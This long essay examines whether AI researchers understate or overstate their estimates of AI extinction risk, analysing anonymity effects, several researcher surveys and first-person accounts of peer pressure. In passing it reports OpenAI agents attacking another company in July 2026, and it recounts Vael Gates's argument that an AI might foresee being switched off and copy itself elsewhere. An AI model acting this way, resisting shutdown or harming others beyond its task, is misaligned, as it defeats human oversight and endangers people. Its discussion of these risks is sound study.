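All these comparisons treat the anonymous answer as the baseline, but people who cannot be identified have less reason to think about their answers as well as less reason to lie. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to admit to more embarrassing things, which many survey researchers had taken as a sign of honesty. But it consistently made their reports less accurate, and it led more of them to give whatever answer took the least effort.

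The same seems to hold for judgments about other people. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than those who answered anonymously. An estimate of extinction risk is also a prediction, and an anonymous respondent who clicks through a long questionnaire might type 10% or 50% because it is a round number.

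Having to justify an estimate does not always improve it. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers cites experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of probabilities, and others in which it made people defensive or more willing to keep spending on failing projects. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability could make people give more weight to irrelevant details. It seems to help most when people learn, before they see the evidence, that they must justify themselves to someone whose views they do not know. Few AI researchers are in that position, since most formed an opinion on the danger long ago and know well what their colleagues think.

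Careless answers distort the gap between anonymous and named averages mainly if they err in one direction. Random errors add noise but leave the average roughly unchanged. Rounding, though, could easily raise it, because a person who believes the risk is 0.3% and does not care to be precise may well write 1%. An anonymous average above the named one could then be mistaken for evidence that researchers fear sceptical colleagues, when the difference came from hasty answers.

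### A direct test on AI researchers

An experiment on AI researchers themselves could use one question with a fixed outcome and date, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The experimenter would randomly divide respondents into four equal groups. The experimenter would tell the first group that their answers will go, with their names, to the organisers of a machine-learning conference, the second that theirs will go to a safety organisation, and the third that theirs will go to their employer. The fourth group would answer anonymously. The question would need identical wording in every group, since Grace and colleagues found that small changes of phrasing shift answers to such questions.

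The older experiments suggest some additions. Respondents should have five minutes to write down their thoughts before they answer, since the shift in the 1989 experiment appeared only among people who had that time. They should not give a private estimate first, because writing it down might reduce the audience effect that the experiment is meant to measure. A fifth group should give named answers to a reader whose views they do not know and who may ask for their reasons. In 1989 the equivalent group gave nearly the same opinions as the anonymous group but thought harder about them, so it may be the better baseline. If the anonymous group had a median of 10%, and the fifth group and the conference group both had 5%, more careful thought would explain the conference group's lower figure at least as well as fear of sceptics would.

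The employer group poses the hardest practical problem. The experimenter would have to actually send the answers to the company, since word of a deception would spread quickly in so small a field. An employee could then suffer for a candid reply. The company could promise not to retaliate, but that would weaken the pressure the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenter would also have to compare company staff only with other company staff, because academics work for universities, which have a different interest in the answers.

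Respondents should agree to take part before they learn which group they are in. Otherwise the most fearful would drop out of the employer group at the start, making the groups different. Some will leave anyway. Suppose 45 out of 100 people in the anonymous group give at least 10%, while in the employer group only 60 out of 100 answer and 18 of them give at least 10%. That is 30% of those who answered, but the share for the whole employer group could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 40 who stayed silent would have given at least 10%, to 58%, if all of them would have. Because that range includes the anonymous group's 45%, the experiment would show that the employer makes people keep quiet, but not whether it raises or lowers the estimates they give.

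By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 370 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 45% to 35%, but only about 85 per group for a fall to 25%. An experiment with five groups would therefore need about 1,900 respondents to detect the smaller fall and about 430 to detect the larger one.

| Result, compared with the baseline | Most likely meaning |
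|---|---|
| Lower estimates for the conference | Researchers understate the risk to machine-learning colleagues |
| Higher estimates for the safety organisation | Researchers overstate the risk to safety colleagues |
| Lower or higher estimates for the employer | Staff expect their company to prefer reassurance, or alarm |
| The same average but a narrower spread | People on both sides of the audience's norm move towards it |
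| The same estimates but fewer replies | The audience silences people without changing what the others say |
| No difference anywhere | These audiences exert little pressure through a survey, or respondents doubt that any answer is anonymous |

The experimenter could ask everyone the question again two weeks later, anonymously. If the groups now gave the same answers, people had earlier adjusted what they said to suit their audience without changing their views. If people who had written to the safety organisation still gave higher estimates than the rest, they had probably come to believe what they wrote.

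## Anonymous surveys of machine-learning and safety researchers

People who suspect AI researchers of hiding their fears usually point to surveys. In the latest large survey, about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Yet researchers mostly sound calm in public. Some commenters on AI risk forums conclude that conformity must explain the difference, because researchers can admit a fear in an anonymous survey without their colleagues thinking less of them.

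Others reply that researchers sound calm because they distrust speculative reasoning. A researcher may type 10% when asked for a guess but refuse to give that number in a lecture because she couldn't defend it. Her public statements would still match her views. Katja Grace, who leads the best-known of these surveys, gives this reply some support in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she defends them. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

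A researcher's other public predictions help show whether she is vague about extinction out of caution or fear. If she dislikes speculation in general, she should be as reluctant to predict that AI will cure most cancers as to predict that it will kill everyone. If she talks freely about cures and is vague only about extinction, a general dislike of speculation cannot be the whole reason. Her colleagues may treat a forecast of cures as enthusiasm and a forecast of extinction as bad science, in which case the demand for caution is itself pressure to conform.

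The forum argument also assumes that the calm speakers and the worried respondents are the same people. They may not be, because respondents disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the latest survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less. If most of the researchers who give talks and interviews come from that quarter, their calm is sincere. Not everyone is calm any more, either. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his estimate of more than 10% and wrote, in a post quoted by the L.A. Times, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

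### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues, and offered them $50 each to take part. Of these, 2,778 replied, and almost all of them answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

| Respondents estimated the probability of | Median answer in 2023 |
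|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which went to everyone, also had a median of 5%.

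The 10% for loss of control is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the one in the first row. A terrorist, for example, might also use AI to design a pathogen. Respondents were assigned to the three versions at random, so the groups should have held about the same views, and the difference probably comes from the wording. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

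The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied to invitations sent to 19,874 addresses, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question (the first row of the table), the median doubled to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

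The doubling suggests a bigger change than the other figures do. The mean on the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when a few of them change their answer. Suppose 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and 48 say 10%, which makes the median 5%. If three of the 52 switch to 10%, the median doubles, even though the other 97 researchers gave the same answers as before.

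Respondents' other forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. The two definitions differ a little, but the survey team said it was unclear why the dates were 56 years apart. If a researcher's forecast can shift by decades with the wording, the researcher may not have a settled estimate to hide.

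These answers are also nearly two years old. The respondents gave them long before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, and some would probably answer differently now.

### A probability and a ranking

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) presents a survey that seems to contradict AI Impacts. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into categories, placing some in two or three. Only 3.4% named existential risk.

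This 3.4% is a share of people, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a probability. If all 100 researchers in a department put the chance of extinction at 5%, but name criminal misuse of AI as their main worry because they regard it as nearly certain, the share naming extinction is 0%. If five of them are instead sure that AI will kill everyone, and the other 95 consider it impossible, the share naming extinction is 5%, but the median probability is 0%.

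Respondents to the UCL survey had many different main worries. The largest category, malicious use, accounted for 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). More than twice as many people named existential risk as wrote that nothing worried them (1.4%).

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12% at most, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. That total is generous, because the advanced AI category includes a respondent who merely found artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting" topic. But O'Donovan and colleagues do group worries about what people do with AI, reporting that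 nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. It seems fair to group worries about what AI might do by itself as well.

The ranking suggests another reason researchers sound calm in public. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but worries more about fraud and fake news will probably talk to a journalist about fraud and fake news. That answer leaves out extinction, but it is candid about what worries the researcher most. One respondent to the UCL survey wrote that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence, and feared what people would do with much more stupid AI. This person would sound calm about extinction in an interview even if no colleague had pressured them.

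Most of the experts in Field's survey agreed that catastrophe deserves attention, but researchers who put its probability at 1% and researchers who put it at 50% could both hold that view.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that company researchers agreed more often than university researchers that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%) and less likely to name environmental harm (almost none versus 2%). Company norms could explain these differences, but so could career choice, because someone who worries about the energy use of data centres has a reason not to work for a firm that builds them.

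Neither survey provides much evidence about the companies whose staff have warned most loudly about AI risk. More than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI Impacts expects that the leading AI companies are under-represented among its respondents, because they publish less and less at the venues where it finds researchers to survey. So neither survey can show how many of Hubinger's colleagues agree with him when he writes "we".

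### Who replies

Most people invited to take part in the surveys did not. About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and about 10% in the 2024 one. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which is roughly the number of replies analysed divided by the number of invitations.

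*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results. A commenter later objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. If so, respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole, which would explain part of the supposed contrast with public calm without anyone having hidden a view.

To limit this problem, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that even if all the missing people had been the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%.

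That calculation covers only people who opened the survey. For the much larger number who never did, AI Impacts relies on comparisons among respondents. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as respondents overall. Only 10.3% said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, as most safety researchers presumably would have, so an excess of safety researchers cannot account for the result. The comparison does not rule out that, among people who knew little about the subject, those with a vague dread of it were keener to reply.

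A moderate bias of this kind could turn a minority into a majority, but the worried researchers would remain a sizeable group under almost any plausible assumption. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share among those invited would be about 34%, and if they had been three times as likely, about 26%. For the true share to be only 5%, they would have to have been about 20 times as likely to reply.

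Some differences in response rates bias the results in the opposite direction. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely than average to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so this could have had little effect on the overall figures.

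Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey, as she does most requests from strangers to do work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculates that such surveys attract more junior researchers because they draw people who get less email or want to be heard. She also criticises the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who attend those conferences might well rank discrimination above extinction, but AI Impacts' critics have not measured how much including them would change the median.

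### The surveyor as an audience

A researcher who fills in a questionnaire is also addressing the people who sent it. If she recognises AI Impacts, she may guess that it takes extinction seriously and give a higher probability of it than she otherwise would, which would be a sponsor effect. If she deletes the invitation because of the name, that contributes to selection bias.

The critics in Scientific American suspect both. Funders of AI Impacts have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. These are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many took what he called the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some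 questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and came to regret it. He objected that it invited baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that others would use the answers to draw attention away from more urgent problems. His regret shows that people may answer a question they object to, but not whether the survey distorted his answer or in which direction.

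These objections are only partly right. None of the three extinction questions in the table above requires respondents to assume that superhuman machines will exist. Van Erven's complaint about mechanisms is fair, because a question that doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction leaves each respondent to imagine something different. But more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, since the only version that named a cause, loss of control, had the highest median.

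Grace's replies deal better with who takes part than with what they say. In 2022 she sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its alarm about AI. Some invitations had no logo. Before any reminders, between 8% and 9% of recipients responded whichever logos she used. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. She compared how many people responded, not what they answered, so the trial does not show whether a MIRI logo raises people's estimates.

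Two other comparisons better test whether recognizing AI Impacts affected the answers. AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, yet the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% both then and in 2023. AI Impacts also looked at groups that were more likely to have heard of it, such as people who had studied in the United States and, probably, people in industry. These groups gave medians of at least 5%, as did the groups less likely to know it. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. It could still have had a smaller effect, because "at least 5%" covers both a group with a median of 5% and a group with a median of 10%.

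AI Impacts also says that the earlier surveys linked in its invitations did not give extinction much prominence. That may be harder to say next time, because the full title of the 2026 report describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", and anyone sent a link to it will learn something about the organisers' concerns before answering.

Grace argues that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please donors. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then introduce bias for the donors' sake. This reasonably answers a charge of dishonesty, but Dietterich's complaint is about emphasis, and people who worry about extinction are likely to write questions about it even if no donor asks them to.

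The answers are some evidence against a strong sponsor effect. In the 2024 round, far more respondents had serious concerns about AI spreading false information than about powerful AI with badly set goals. If respondents had mainly wanted to please an organisation that worries about extinction, they would probably not have ranked the two in that order.

### How the answer format can change the estimate

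AI Impacts asks for a percentage, and many people find small percentages hard to express. In a 2023 experiment discussed on the AI Impacts page, Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

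Grace doubts that the typical answer of 5% in her survey stands for a number as small as one in a million, since a person who believed that and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10%, 25% or more, and it would be strange if they were all mistakenly trying to express a tiny fraction. If thinking about the question exposed the error, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines should have given lower estimates than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher.

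These are good reasons to think that 5% is not just a slip, but they don't show that it is closer than the "1 in X" answer to what respondents believe. The lightning example may have lowered people's answers, and an empty percentage box may have raised them. If respondents' views are that easy to move, it makes little sense to call a difference of a few points between a survey answer and a public remark concealment.

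### UCL's own framing

The same doubts apply to the UCL team's survey, because the team has expectations of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and allowing them no other way to frame risk. They call existential risk "speculative" and present their 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's emphasis on that risk. A respondent who noticed that the questions came from a group interested in responsible innovation might have guessed that the team cared more about jobs, privacy and bias than about extinction.

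The form of the question also favours certain answers. If a survey asks people only for their greatest worry, a risk that everyone ranks second gets no mentions. The AI Impacts survey has the opposite problem, because it asks everyone to estimate the probability of extinction, including people who never think about it. Each survey therefore produced the sort of result one might expect given its organisers' interests, and could have done so even if every respondent answered sincerely.

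AI Impacts complains that the UCL team does not appear to have tried to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The team does concede that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Because the team offered no payment, interest in the subject probably influenced who took part more than it did in AI Impacts' survey, which offered $50.

The two teams could test how much the surveyor affects the answers by swapping questions. If UCL asked for a probability and got a median near 10%, AI Impacts' name would be unlikely to explain the result of the AI Impacts survey. If AI Impacts asked for people's greatest worry and 15% named extinction, readers might reasonably suspect a sponsor effect or a difference in who replied to each team.

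### Safety researchers

People often suspect that safety researchers privately fear more than they say. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

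Bensinger removed respondents' names and shuffled the answers before publishing them, so the survey was anonymous to readers, but he must have known who some of the respondents were. He also published the affiliations of the 27 people who had stated one, along with the kind of research they did, so a colleague in a small team might have been able to guess who gave which answer.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would answer more than 10% to a question close to his first. Only 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did. Even a member of the field had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. A newcomer with the same impression might feel pressure to fit in by stating a higher risk than most people in the field believed.

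Another group had surveyed a similar population in August 2020 and got much lower numbers. The table lists that group's question about existential catastrophe from AI next to Bensinger's second question.

| | Survey of August 2020 | Bensinger's survey of May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 | 44 |
| Median probability | 10% | 30% |
| Mean probability | 23% | 40% |
| MIRI staff among those who stated an affiliation | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
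| How people answered | By choosing from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90% | By writing any number |

The 2020 question was broader in one respect, since it included catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so it should have produced higher estimates. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey thought Bensinger's employer might explain part of the difference. Respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, and some had just followed an online discussion in which he argued for that view. They may have adjusted their answers towards his, out of deference or a wish to please.

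The MIRI staff among the respondents cannot explain the whole gap between the two surveys. Their median was 70%, far above everyone else's, but respondents who stated another affiliation still had a median of 26%. The rest of the difference could come from the sponsor effect, the wording, the answer format or the choice of people to invite. All four changed between the surveys, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Bensinger suspected the list of options, which might have led respondents to think that low estimates were normal.

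Commenters also discussed whether safety researchers give lower estimates under their own names. One had collected about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from named people at the same organisations, and found that Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest. This would be expected if named people lower their estimates to avoid looking strange. But the collection also included three anonymous surveys, one of which was the 2020 survey, and their estimates were lower than Bensinger's too. As the commenter acknowledged, anonymity alone therefore cannot explain why his were so high.

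Bensinger suggested that the published estimates might look low because optimists may be readier to publish a number. A researcher who says in public that the danger is small but worth attention sounds sober, while one who says it is large risks sounding like a crank. In that case, pressure from outsiders would silence the most worried researchers. Critics of the field suspect that researchers overstate the risk, which would instead result from pressure by other safety researchers.

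Estimates from people close to the field have remained high. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. All of them had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, and attendees who refused may have held different views. Their median was two and a half times that of the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, even though the AI Impacts question had no 2100 deadline. Selection, persuasion and conformity pressure could each explain the difference.

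### Anonymous answers without public ones

None of these surveys compares a person's anonymous answer with what the same person says in public, so they can't show whether researchers who sound calm in public are sincere. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers privately put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and that 20 of the 100 discuss AI risk in public, all of them calmly. Those 20 may all be sincere if they come from the less worried half, but if they come from the more worried half, they are all understating the risk as they see it. The survey results and the public statements would be the same in both cases.

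Surveyors could compare researchers' survey answers with their public statements. AI Impacts writes to researchers individually, and Grace says she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. Bensinger knew who some of his respondents were. With respondents' permission, either could have made this comparison and published only the average difference, without revealing any individual's answer.

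The comparison would still be difficult. Many researchers have never said anything in public about extinction, and those who have were rarely answering the survey's question. A remark that AI "probably won't kill us all" is consistent with an anonymous answer of 2% or 40%. Asking for permission would also lead some people to decline, and a researcher who believes the chance is 40% but tells colleagues it is 2% would have the most reason to do so.

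## First-person accounts of pressure from colleagues

Surveys of what researchers think about AI risk rarely cover what they fear would happen if they told their colleagues. Some researchers have discussed this in essays, interviews and forum comments, though most of their accounts are about other people. They mention sceptical colleagues who make it embarrassing to worry, safety colleagues who reward alarm, and a habit among safety researchers of sounding moderate in front of politicians.

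### Machine-learning colleagues

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, a system that could handle almost any intellectual task. Legg has since recalled that in those years, colleagues were likely to dismiss anyone who talked about that goal as eccentric or unscientific. The stigma applied to the subject itself, so it affected enthusiasts as well as researchers worried about the risks. Those who wanted to warn about general AI had the additional problem of first having to say that it was possible.

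Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, was not seriously worried about AI risk until 2023. In his essay from that year, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which argued that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument but still believed AI research was on a good course. Like many of his colleagues, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that it would be hard to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody knew how to build. He carried on with his work, "somehow looking the other way".

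ChatGPT changed his mind. After its release in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. By the time he wrote the essay, he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio blames the delay mainly on self-image. He says researchers want to believe their work does good, so they find it painful to consider that it might do great harm, and they look for reassuring arguments. He gave a similar explanation in an interview that August. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares the experience to thinking you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

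He does not say that colleagues would have penalised him for worrying. He comes closest when he remarks that it is hard to accept having been wrong, both for oneself and "in the eyes of others". He also did not have to leave a job to speak, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he left Google in 2023. His colleagues seem to have influenced him mainly through their reassuring arguments, which is informational influence. The arguments affected what he believed, so before 2023 there was probably little or no gap between what he believed and what he said. An anonymous survey in 2019 would have accurately recorded him as fairly calm.

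Bengio may also be too hard on himself. The AI systems of 2019 were much weaker than those of 2023, so a well-informed person with no career to defend could have expected human-level AI to take many decades. People who have changed their minds may later mistake a fair reading of the evidence they had for denial.

Scientific caution can also lead researchers to understate a danger, even if they fear nobody's disapproval. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi, who thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down that possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

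Vael Gates interviewed machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022 and described 86 of the interviews in a talk at Stanford that June (Gates, 2022). The invitations did not mention risks from advanced AI. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked about the benefits and dangers of AI, what the interviewees' colleagues thought, and how those opinions should change. These questions gave the interviewees a good opportunity to mention stigma, but Gates's summary of the answers includes nobody who feared colleagues' disapproval for worrying about AI. The interviewees complained about the public instead, and many were tired of comparisons with the Terminator films. That irritation might lead a researcher to sound especially calm to a journalist, whatever colleagues think.

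Many interviewees did not seem to have a settled view to hide, so any who sounded calm about AI's dangers may simply not have thought about them. Most had never thought about what AI would be like in 50 years, which Gates attributed to a lack of incentives. Only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

The interviewer, Gates, was also an audience. When interviewees said that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, Gates often objected that a system as intelligent as a human might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The arguments may have persuaded them, but some may have said this out of politeness to an interviewer they had enjoyed talking to. Few of the researchers Gates contacted had agreed to an interview,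 and those who did were probably friendlier than average.

People at the Stanford talk answered some of the same questions in a chat that everyone could read, just after hearing Gates argue for 23 minutes that the danger deserved attention. Almost every answer that Gates read out agreed that intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, whereas the interviewees had been divided. The talk may have persuaded its listeners, or attracted people who already agreed. It is also harder to disagree in a chat where others have already agreed.

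### Safety colleagues

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that incentives in and around the field distorted forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, known as timelines, towards early dates. A short timeline makes the risk more urgent, even if the estimate of the risk is not high, and an organisation that works on an urgent problem can more easily ask for money. Part of her evidence was how researchers on Twitter had criticised Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of deep learning, and what their replies showed about attitudes in the field.

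Taylor was describing other people's incentives and did not claim that they were all lying. Asked about her choice of words, she replied that she did not know how aware even the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, and that such a scheme works the same way whether or not its organiser is conscious of it. One commenter objected to using "scam" for honest statements that rest on unconscious bias. The distinction between lying and unconscious bias matters for any claim about conformity, because researchers who sincerely believe a biased forecast are saying what they think.

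The same commenter further objected that most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked for non-profits, so the optimism of technology executives had little bearing on them. He also thought that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about a bias towards late dates, which she denied.

Another commenter gave reasons to suspect a bias towards late dates. This person wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and that colleagues regarded them as properly sceptical. Some had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field failed to deliver what it promised, and they did not want to be blamed for the next one. Taylor accepted elsewhere in the discussion that there was also a pull towards mainstream opinion, including fairly long timelines. She and this critic may both have been right, since a machine-learning department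 and a safety non-profit can reward different forecasts.

Secrecy complicated the dispute, because a researcher who expects human-level AI soon may hasten it by explaining why. For example, she may have noticed that two existing techniques would work well together, and if she says so, somebody may combine them sooner. If she stays silent while colleagues who expect no such breakthrough argue freely, public debate would lean towards long timelines. But secrecy would also protect a researcher whose reasons were bad, because nobody else could examine them. One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that researchers publish their forecast, say roughly what share of it rests on reasons they will not disclose, and explain the rest.

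Short timelines have become much more common since then. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has written that even "long" timelines have shortened considerably. She recalls that before ChatGPT, proponents of short timelines had to argue that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI. In 2025, a participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay returned to it and admitted having badly underestimated AI's practical impact. However, a forecast can prove accurate even if some people made it to please their colleagues.

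In more recent forum discussions, safety researchers and their readers describe influence without mentioning a penalty. Two commenters describe people whose beliefs change along with what they say. One thought it unsurprising that many people in a fast-growing field cannot explain why they expect AI soon, because it is more efficient to specialise and rely on others for the rest. They considered the arguments for short timelines weaker than proponents usually assume, but strong enough to act on. The other described a drift towards anxiety, saying that people rely on the mood around them because AI forecasts are hard to check, and that somebody who thinks they may die within a few years finds it hard to stay calm.

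The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a related doubt in a 2023 essay on his scepticism about existential risk from AI. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to join the field and spend years improving them, while those who don't usually do something else. A newcomer therefore hears polished arguments for alarm and few equally polished objections. This selection effect could mislead the newcomer even if everyone in the field were sincere and welcomed dissent. One reply is that machine-learning departments also select their members, so neither group's consensus is a neutral sample of informed opinion.

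Some academics think the risk of extinction gets too much attention. In 2023 Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, complained that talk of extinction was crowding out discussion of AI's real benefits and harms. He said this under his own name, so his complaint is better evidence of a disagreement about what deserves attention than of a fear of speaking openly.

The machine-learning audience may have changed since then. Alex Reisner reported for The Atlantic from the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego and, according to Futurism's summary, found many attendees speaking in grand terms about the risks of a hypothetical general AI while overlooking the technology's mundane drawbacks. This is one journalist's impression, and attendees may have told him what they thought would interest a journalist. If he is right, speakers can no longer assume that everyone at NeurIPS will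 laugh at talk of extinction, and those who want to discuss biased hiring software may now feel out of place.

### Safety researchers who soften their warnings

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that many people who fear AI sound less worried than they are, particularly in Washington. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest statements were along the lines that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself until it wiped out humanity, and said this could start within three years.

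The guests had changed the subject to a danger they thought the official would take seriously, rather than giving a false probability of extinction. Soares also criticises people who understate the danger by calling it "unlikely but extreme" when they believe it is substantial. He thinks people in both cases correctly expect to feel uncomfortable if they depart from what everyone else is saying, but wrongly conclude from this that their listeners will react badly.

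Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to write about extinction explicitly and to propose stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too mild for politicians to see what it was about, citing Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary new industry. He acknowledged that the episode fitted both explanations.

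Soares's other evidence comes from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Several members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would do so in public. If researchers keep quiet because they think officials are dismissive, and worried officials keep quiet for fear of looking strange, each group can mistake the other's silence for a lack of concern. However, Soares had an interest in selling the book, and in the same essay he asked readers to preorder it.

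Soares's readers offered several reasons for measured language. One, who agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, warned against treating a contentious claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid and find it harder to voice their real objections. The same reader argued that a stronger version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and would not have won over the companies and investors who opposed it. Soares recalled that he too had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass, but had thought it would improve public debate, though he said this could be hindsight.

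Another reader, who reasoned from a risk of about 25%, defended moderation differently. At that level, a badly designed attempt to stop AI could leave the world worse off, so this reader could not honestly tell people that the race "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what should replace it. The reader compared doing so to Iranian leftists campaigning against the Shah without knowing what would follow him. Hesitation from someone with this view accurately reflects what they believe.

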